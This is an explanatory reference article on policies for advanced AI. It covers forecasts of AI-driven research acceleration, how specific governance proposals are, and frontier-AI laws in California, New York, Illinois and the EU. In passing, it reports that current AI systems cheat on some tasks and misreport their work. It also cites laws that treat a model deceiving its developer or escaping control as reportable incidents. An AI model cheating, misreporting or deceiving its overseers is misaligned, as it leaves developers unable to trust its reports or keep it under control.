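# Policies to prepare societies and international institutions for advanced AI, and why proposals have stayed vague

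## What it means to prepare for advanced AI

Preparing for advanced AI means changing laws, public services and agreements between countries before much more capable AI systems arrive, so that their arrival does less harm and more good. "Advanced" here means substantially more capable than the systems in use at a given time, up to and beyond human level in most cognitive work, so what counts as advanced changes as the technology improves. Some of this work resembles ordinary regulation of a risky industry, and some is closer to civil defence or arms control. In all of it, governments have to plan for systems that do not yet exist, without knowing when they will arrive.

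### How fast AI is moving

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of building their own successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gathers the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with people giving only broad direction, and by August it did 26%. The best systems have gone from handling AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds in 2023 to handling tasks that take hours to days now. They still cheat on some tasks and misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve.

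*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists AI results outside AI research, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much quantum computers can speed things up, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Much of this progress comes from computing power, or "compute". Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: computing power per dollar (about 1.5 times), spending on hardware (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times). The product is a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They also assume, conservatively, that the cost of computing falls fourfold each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

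Those trends describe steady, fast growth, but Chan and colleagues are more worried about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does AI research so well that years of progress take months. The main analysis depends on r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, each improvement enlarges the automated workforce, but further improvements get harder to find. If r is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress slows. At exactly 1 the pace holds, and above 1 it accelerates. Estimates from historical data in three branches of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace would reach ten times today's in about a year and a half.

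The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". The data are thin, the calculation starts from full automation, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stall the process. Another respectable view, which Genewein and colleagues attribute to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is that AI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than the internet's and slow enough for societies to adjust. Nobody can rule out either possibility at present, so a sensible plan has to be worth having under both.

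### The vocabulary

People in this field define advanced AI either by its effects or by its abilities. The term "transformative AI" refers to effects. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving. A system could meet his definition while lacking many human abilities, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences. One of his more detailed tests is whether AI could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016.

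This bar is higher than readers tend to assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution far exceeds the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. Even quite serious developments therefore fall below the bar. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that mass surveillance, for example, could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments and still be a far smaller change than an industrial revolution. A government might well want a policy on mass surveillance even so.

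Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, but writers set the threshold differently. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system only about as capable as a median human. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes something in between, a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. A ban on "superintelligence" would apply much sooner under some of these definitions than under others.

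Legislators need a definition they can check, so they have turned to the frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and is reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning. A developer can usually tell in advance whether a planned model will exceed this compute threshold, but it is harder to tell whether a model will be "transformative".

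The threshold does not change as AI advances. Suppose a company trains a model with just over 10^26 operations. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, a rival's model could match it two years later with about a ninth of the compute and fall outside the law. Meanwhile, the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, so the threshold also covers a growing number of models that are far from the frontier. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology will begin annual reviews of the definition, in which it can recommend changes but not make them.

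Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as one that is more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but less specific than a particular intervention. It gives "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" as a comparison from global health. The AI equivalent might be "license large computing clusters". That goal gives a legislator a rough direction, but it leaves open who issues the licence, how large a cluster must be to need one, and what happens to someone who runs a cluster without one.

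### Builders, societies and states

Proposals aim at three different things: the companies that build AI, the societies that have to live with it, and the relations between states.

Rules on builders are meant to change what companies make and how carefully they make it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary company promises into public accountability, backed by monitoring and enforcement. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider going further, with standard reports on how much research AI is doing inside each company and perhaps outside evaluation before a company uses a new model internally. This kind of preparation is the easiest to specify in detail because few companies are at the frontier and a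 legislature already has authority over those in its territory.

Helping a society absorb AI is a more scattered task. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the fullest case for it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, would not be enough, because we can't count on aligned AI to solve all the remaining problems. They imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, with technology advancing faster but people and institutions working at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on his reply to Khrushchev. Some of the resulting problems would arrive before any superintelligent adviser did, and some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people start on them beforehand.

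Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time. Faster design does little to close that gap, so the factories and distribution plans have to exist before an outbreak. Falling costs are another reason to prepare. Even if the best models stopped improving, almost everyone would eventually be able to afford work that only a few rich companies can afford now, and rules on a handful of frontier developers would do little about that.

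Arrangements between states address a problem that domestic law cannot. A country that expects a rival to turn a small lead in AI into a decisive military one has a reason to strike or threaten first. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing incident reports, running war games, and negotiating agreements against the most destabilising uses. They also call for funding research on verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. Without working verification, the parties to an arms-control treaty have to rely heavily on trust.

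The three kinds of preparation depend on one another. A country that slows its own companies loses more if other countries carry on, and no foreign government can be confident in a promise to slow down if the government making it cannot tell what is happening in its own data centres.

### Who writes the proposals

Research institutes, such as the Institute for Law & AI and Rethink Priorities, produce much of the literature. They want to be useful to officials and to have other researchers see their work as careful. They also need funders; Open Philanthropy, for example, commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey. These conditions favor thorough work but give researchers no particular reason to risk their reputations by backing one bill.

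Campaign groups need supporters, which may discourage them from proposing details. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* briefly calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. It has more than 71,000 signatories, ranging from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and some of them would probably not have signed if it had named an enforcement agency. But campaigners can also do detailed work. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's source.

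AI companies know the most and have the most at stake. Much of the evidence a regulator would want exists only inside these companies, which also publish their own policy advice, such as OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*. They have an obvious interest in rules that codify what they already do. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. This doesn't make a company's proposal wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely what the proposal leaves out.

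Legislators usually have to give up some of a bill's content to win votes. A committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025) lists the provisions removed from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns: independent audits from 2030, coverage of developers with revenues between $100 million and $500 million, and a power for the state's attorney general to adjust a definition by regulation. International bodies that want a role in governing AI, such as the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, face a harsher version of this problem because they depend on their members' consent, which favours texts that every member can sign.

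The groups overlap a good deal. Chan and colleagues' paper has coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes.

### From describing a problem to prescribing a policy

In *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas sorts work in the field by how it helps decision-makers. Some work clarifies the problem, including how soon advanced AI might come, who is likely to build it, and how it might go wrong. Other work identifies options, meaning the people and organisations whose decisions matter and the tools they could use. Prescriptive work recommends which of these options to take.

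For example, a study of where advanced computer chips come from clarifies the problem. A researcher then identifies options by noting that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and that governments could require licences, inspections or limits built into the hardware. A prescription combines such options. Maas cites a proposal for controls in chip firmware, inspections and supply-chain monitoring, which would together stop anyone from using large numbers of specialised chips for training runs that break agreed rules.

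Maas admits that the literature had more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. The prescriptive part of the review is still long. It lists licensing regimes, pauses, a global cap on compute, a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" and several versions of a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, without comparing or ranking them. A minister could read the whole list and still not know which to do first, or which official should do it. This is partly because a review gives each idea only a line or two. But a proposal can also be prescriptive in Maas's sense and leave most of the practical decisions to somebody else.

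Before 2023, people worried about advanced AI asked governments for little. Allan Dafoe, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called AI governance a new and relatively neglected field. In autumn 2022, Rethink Priorities was still asking 229 specialists what they thought of funding 53 possible intermediate goals. It received 107 replies and shared the summary only on request. Lists of ideas came in 2023. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reported what 51 experts thought of 50 statements about what AI laboratories should do, and Muehlhauser published twelve tentative goals for US policy on Open Philanthropy's website. By 2025, people were arguing about the vagueness itself. When the Future of Life Institute released its statement that October, a forum post, *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, defended it, arguing that people first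 needed to know how many others objected to building superintelligence, and that this did not require a particular policy. In 2026, companies and campaigners went into more detail. Amodei turned to policy in an essay in June, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Chan and colleagues cite on how countries might verify an agreement to slow AI down.

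## What separates a specific policy from a call for caution

How specific a proposal is depends more on whether somebody has made the decisions needed to carry it out than on its length. A three-page bill can settle almost all of them, while a long white paper can leave an official with nothing definite to do.

Drafting a bill is a good way to find out what those decisions are. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wrote model legislation for Congress. One of the most frequent questions his staff heard about their draft was which Cabinet department should run the new office, so they studied the organisation charts of the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. They learned early on from NIST employees that NIST, the federal standards agency, does not regulate anyone and had no interest in hosting enforcement work. Academic papers rarely mention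 NIST's preferences. The staff decided that Commerce would need a new regulatory office. The Center for AI Policy (2025) called this office the Frontier AI Administration in the version it released in April 2025. The office would review independent audits and issue permits for general-purpose systems that cost at least $1 billion to train.

### A test with seven parts

The seven questions below were written for this reference and are not an established standard. They come from drafters' accounts of what they had to decide and from the parts that working bills contain.

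1. Actor: which named body has to act?
2. Legal authority: what law lets it act?
3. Trigger: what event or threshold brings the rule into force for a particular company, model or machine?
4. Duty: what does the company or agency then have to do, and by when?
5. Means of checking: how would anyone find out that it had not done so?
6. Penalty: what happens to it then?
7. Budget and review: who pays for the staff, and on what date does somebody have to look at the rule again?

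A proposal can answer a question itself or say who must answer it and by when. Legislatures routinely delegate technical detail, often sensibly, so a bill that orders an agency to write testing standards within a year is specific enough on that point. Some questions don't apply to some policies (a research grant needs no penalty). The seven questions also differ in importance. Legal authority matters more than a review date, because an agency can't start work without it, while a rule with no review date may become outdated.

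### One idea at four levels of detail

Almost everyone who worries about AI can agree that governments should watch AI computing power, but nobody could tell whether a government had followed that advice.

The next level is an intermediate goal, such as licensing large computing clusters. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) combined this with tracking the most advanced chips. These proposals make it much clearer what the government is trying to monitor, but not which agency would do it.

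A third version includes a policy instrument, a requirement that owners of large data centres report them to the Department of Commerce. This specifies who must act and what they must do, but not what counts as "large", what the report must contain or what happens if an owner doesn't file one.

Senator Mitt Romney's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* specifies most of this. It covers any set of machines on one site with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, linked by fast networking for training frontier models. Owners must report their name and the machines' location to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who can fine them up to $1 million a day for failing to comply. The bill authorises $50 million for the Under Secretary's office. The threshold is consistent with the rest of the bill, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26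 operations. A data centre at the threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would perform that many in about eleven and a half days.

Even this text has gaps, which the seven questions help to find. A data centre a tenth of that size could train the same model in about four months and would not have to report. AI chips run several times faster at low numerical precision, but the bill does not specify the precision at which to count operations, so an owner near the threshold could dispute whether they had crossed it. The bill gives the office no power to inspect unreported sites. The Secretary of Commerce must suggest changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, but the bill requires no such review of the data-centre threshold. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

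Green-Lowe makes the same point about research papers. A typical author writes that the government could require owners of advanced chips to register where they are. He would rather read that the Department of Energy should hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of every H100 and A100, two models of Nvidia chip. His version supplies a department, a headcount, a timetable and a list of products. It still lacks a legal authority and a penalty, and a list of named chips goes out of date with each new generation. But unlike the vaguer proposal, it gives readers details to dispute. Three people may be too few, and the Department of Commerce, which already administers export controls on chips, may be better placed than Energy to do the work.

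### A specific paper that is not a bill

A proposal can do well on the test without being in legal language. Green-Lowe's own example of a good white paper is *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a 2024 memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. They wanted the government to hear about dangerous new AI abilities before the public did. The memo condenses a longer report, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024).

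Suppose a company finds that a model in development can break into simulated computer systems without help. Under the plan, the company tells an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The office passes the report to the federal cybersecurity agency, which confirms the finding and arranges for operators of power grids and similar systems to use the model to find their own weaknesses first. Other agencies would lead on other dangers, and the suggested lead for nuclear weapons is the National Nuclear Security Administration.

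The duty to report would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The proposal lists what a report should contain and what it should leave out, such as the model's architecture and training data, because thieves would want them. It budgets $8 million in the first year for between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That range is wide, so the budget is clearly a first estimate, but a congressional committee could start from it.

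The memo also asked Congress to legislate rather than rely on President Biden's executive order, under which companies were already sending the bureau some reports. It warned that the next administration might overturn the order or a court might reject its legal basis. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The memo is weaker on checking and penalties. Protection for whistleblowers would help expose a company that hid a result, but the memo proposes no punishment for hiding one. It would give somebody the power to change the compute threshold but sets no date for doing so. Green-Lowe thinks a legislator who liked the plan could hand it straight to Congress's drafting office. That seems right, provided the legislator is ready to choose a penalty.

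### Twelve ideas from 2023

Muehlhauser wrote that, to his knowledge, none of his twelve ideas had "been worked out in enough detail to allow for immediate implementation", although experts had begun drafting details for most of them. He added that his post did not specify exactly what readers should advocate or how.

None of the twelve proposals names a federal agency, a statute to act under, a budget or a review date. None sets a penalty, though the two funding ideas and the antitrust exemption don't need one. The table shows what else each proposal lacked and the latest known step towards it.

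| Idea | Also missing or incomplete | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on frontier models | Trigger only suggested (as much compute as $1 billion bought in 2023); limits on remote access undefined; no checks | Commerce issued controls on model weights in January 2025 and said in May 2025 that it would rescind them |
| 2. Security features on advanced chips | Which chips, and which of several features | A pending defence bill takes in language on location checks for exported chips |
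| 3. Track chips and license big clusters | Size of a cluster that needs a licence; how tracking works | The same language would help to track exported chips; it does not license clusters |
| 4. License frontier development | Trigger; conditions for getting a licence; checks | A Senate bill would require approval before release |
| 5. Information security rules | Trigger; level of protection; checks | California makes large developers publish their practices but sets no minimum |
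| 6. Testing and independent audit | Trigger; which tests; what counts as passing; who may audit | Three federal proposals would set up evaluations; the White House wants outside auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| 7. Fund alignment and related research | Which research, and how much money | A $20 million federal allocation in 2023; Green-Lowe knew of no drafted successor in 2025 |
| 8. Fund defensive security research | Which research, and how much money | A Pentagon competition that ended in 2025 paid for AI that patches software, not for protecting models |
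| 9. Antitrust exemption for safety work | Which companies and which conversations | In 2025 Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had drafted even a waiver letter |
| 10. Incident reporting | Which incidents; deadline; checks | Law in California; a federal version cleared a House committee in 2026 |
| 11. Clearer liability for developers | Standard of care; who pays when a user causes the harm | California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have clarified some of this, in 2024 |
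| 12. Rapid shutdown of clusters | Size of cluster; who may order a shutdown, and when | SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut models down; it fell to the same veto |

The list's missing details left it open to hostile readings. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, accepted some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, as they do when they approve a new iPhone. For the third to sixth ideas, he could not tell how strict the standard would be or who would decide. He thought the second, on chip features, might be a plan for total surveillance of computers, and asked whether he could still bring one in from Mexico. Muehlhauser had written only about cutting-edge chips, but he had not said which chips counted as cutting-edge, so an opponent could assume the worst.

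The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way of verifying where exported AI chips are, to stop smuggling to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. A general call for chip security would probably never have prompted that conversation. By 9 December, the annual defence bill included language from the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

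Licensing and testing have advanced further than one would have guessed in 2023. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three federal proposals that would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. None of the three is close to passing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. States have moved faster, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, mainly with laws and bills on publishing safety plans.

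Statutory wording can still leave open the hardest question, which is how much risk to accept. In the July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act*, another of the three, risk mitigation is "acceptable" if it is adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Two honest regulators could apply that test to the same model and disagree completely. The bill is far more specific than a call for safe AI in most respects, but not much more specific on this question.

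The organisation that published Muehlhauser's list, now called Coefficient Giving, wants more of the drafting done in advance. Caleb Watney, who recently became its head of public policy, argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* for having well-vetted ideas ready, because nobody can predict when a chance to change policy will come.

### The extinction statement and the pause letter

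The two best-known public appeals of 2023 fare very differently on the test. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading scientists and company executives. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It answers none of the seven questions, and a government could meet it by signing a treaty or by giving a speech. Its purpose was to show that eminent people took the risk seriously, and it didn't need to specify policies to do that. But we can't tell from a signature which policies the signatory would accept.

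The open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published in March was more definite. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That supplies an actor, a duty and a minimum duration. The trigger is shakier, because the letter gave no measure of "powerful" and a developer cannot be sure how capable a model will be before training it. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable but did not explain how anyone would verify it. If the laboratories refused, governments were to impose a moratorium, under no particular law. (The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from 2025, likewise has a deadline but leaves governments to agree on the lines.)

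The Future of Life Institute's later recommendations to the US Senate added a way to check compliance and a consequence for failing, which the letter lacked. The institute asked for licensing of the most advanced general-purpose systems, with developers having to prove that a system was fit for release. Auditors from the government, or accredited by it, would be able to prohibit a release.

### Scoring proposals by machine

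Software that could do this sorting would be useful, since hundreds of AI bills are in circulation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, July 2026) presents the most developed attempt, a tool that scores a document from 0 to 100 on each of five policy aims: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security.

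The researchers wrote 31 short definitions of things a policy might address, such as testing requirements or whistleblower protection. Their software cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words and turns each passage and each definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the passages with the definitions and keeps the best match for each definition. The researchers built the tool with 91 documents, mostly American, which they chose with help from interviews with 24 experts. They tested it on 883 US government documents from AGORA, the legal database.

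The scores measure which subjects a text discusses. Carvão and colleagues explain that the scores do not measure legal force, and that the tool cannot tell a clause that requires something from one that exempts companies from it. A bill abolishing independent audits could therefore score about as well on audits as a bill imposing them. Muehlhauser's sixth idea, on testing, would probably also score well, although it binds nobody. One of the experts suggested adding a line on enforcement to every set of definitions. That would have been only a small step towards measuring specificity, since a passage that deplores weak enforcement might also match the line.

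The tool is not very precise even at its own task. Most of the similarity scores fall between 40 and 65, and the 20 documents the researchers chose as models of safety policy averaged 53.3 on safety and 54.7 on national security. The researchers regard this overlap as a real feature of AI policy, and to some extent it must be, since cybersecurity belongs to both. They also acknowledge that the method tends to push scores towards the middle. The tool may well save time for a legislator who wants to know what a stack of bills is about, but it can't identify which of those bills an agency could carry out.

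### Precise and still wrong

A policy can pass all seven parts of the test and still be bad. For example, Commerce can satisfy the Chip Security Act by requiring "periodic" audits of the sites where exported chips are supposed to be. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that smugglers can prepare for inspections unless they are random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The clause does name a means of checking, but if Commerce chose predictable visits, a competent smuggler could defeat it. Rehman also thinks the deadlines, one of them a full year, are much too long given how fast AI is moving.

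Whether a policy is specific and whether it is worth having are separate questions. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, on the blog Noahpinion, argues that any measure should do little harm if the feared risks never appear, and should avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A bill could name its agency, threshold and fines and still fail both tests. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, reports that some proposals look great until one traces their effects through a scenario. Specific proposals at least contain enough detail to be checked this way.

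A precise policy can also leave out the danger that first worried people. Romney's bill forbids the new office to require evaluations for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. This clear limit would have spared companies an open-ended list of tests, but it would also have left the office unable to require a test of whether a model was likely to escape its developers' control.

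## Domestic rules for companies that build frontier models

Four laws apply to companies that build frontier models, or soon will: state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union's AI Act. All four require a company to write down how it will deal with severe risks and then follow that plan. They differ in how far anyone outside the company can check that it does, and only the AI Act lets a government take a model off the market.

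| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for the full set |
| Yearly revenue for the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue test |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
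| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

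The three states define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model has to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. European law covers more risks, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The AI Act describes companies' duties only broadly, so the European deadlines and outside evaluations in the table come from a Code of Practice that companies sign voluntarily.

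### Publishing a safety plan

Disclosure is the lightest requirement for a company. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires large developers to publish a plan on ten topics, including how they decide that a model has become dangerous, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage the risks of using models internally. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. In New York and Illinois, a company needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

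Companies don't need the California government's approval for their plans, but the attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish a plan, doesn't follow it, or makes a materially false statement about following it. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it, so the embarrassment would probably matter more to most of these companies.

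The bigger weakness is that the company decides what the plan contains. SB 53 does not set a maximum level of acceptable risk. A developer could set its danger thresholds so high that no model ever reached them, and still comply. It could also loosen the plan later, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million must still publish a short report on each model and tell the state about serious incidents. But in all three states, the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers, so they don't cover such a company. A well-funded start-up with hardly any sales could easily be in this position.

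The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding. It requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law at the companies' expense. The legislature had first passed a tougher version. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

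The compromise gave the state power to write more detailed rules, which addresses Hochul's fair criticism that the bill was vague. It also removed a requirement for outside evaluation and, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Lowering the fines did not make the bill more specific.

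### What California gave up after SB 1047

New York's negotiators could draw on California's experience. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to CSIS, developers would also have had to be able to shut their models down and to report incidents within 72 hours, and companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train, along with some cheaper models built on top of others.

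Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their report. According to the California Assembly analysis, the newer bill is "much narrower than its predecessor".

SB 53 kept the compute threshold, the incident reports and the protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the duties on cluster owners, and the legislature later removed the audits. Newsom's stated objection to the earlier bill, that it didn't cover small models, applies at least as strongly to the law he signed, which doesn't cover them either and adds a revenue test. The more important difference was probably that SB 53 required little that the major companies weren't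 already doing.

The trade has some merit, because a company can tell whether it has published a plan and followed it, but it can't be sure in advance whether a court will find a risk unreasonable. That uncertainty burdens careful developers as well as reckless ones. But removing it left California with no rule against releasing a dangerous model, as long as the company has described its approach honestly.

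### Reporting incidents

A state that has read a company's plan still needs to know when something goes wrong. The three state laws share a list of four "critical safety incidents":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
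- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The first three require that harm has already happened. If someone stole a very dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. That seems too late, since a warning is most useful before the thief uses the model.

California gives a company 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by prolonging an internal investigation. All three states require a company to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The European code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity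 breach, ten for a death and fifteen for lesser harms.

Members of the public can also file reports, but a state would mostly have to rely on the company or its staff to learn of an incident inside a laboratory. The reports are confidential, and California must start producing anonymised summaries in January 2027, New York in January 2028 and Illinois in January 2029, so there is no official public count of companies' reports yet.

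### Protecting employees who report problems

Employees are an important check on whether developers follow the rules. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Employees who are punished for reporting can sue. If they show that their report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

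The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and might not help if what the engineer noticed was legal.

Illinois copied most of these terms but not the remedy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets no fines for retaliation and creates no new right to sue, so an employee would depend on the state's older Whistleblower Act. The bill also has a wrong cross-reference, exempting whistleblowers' reports from public disclosure "under Section 30" when the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act entirely, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.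 It costs little, and most of the other frameworks include it.

### Outside testing and audits

Illinois went further than the other two on outside scrutiny. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, give it unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that hides an incident.

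In an audit of this kind, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which mainly means whether it published a plan and kept to it. If the plan is weak, a company can pass the audit with a dangerous model. Finding out what the model can do requires a separate evaluation, in which experts try to get it to help with a pathogen or break into a computer network. Under the European code, companies should use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts.

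That second exception could be used often. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the companies. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the Illinois audits "all liability and no standards" (quoted in Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*). This is partly right, because the act tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and nobody has yet agreed on what those are for frontier AI. The delay to 2028 gives the profession some time to work them out.

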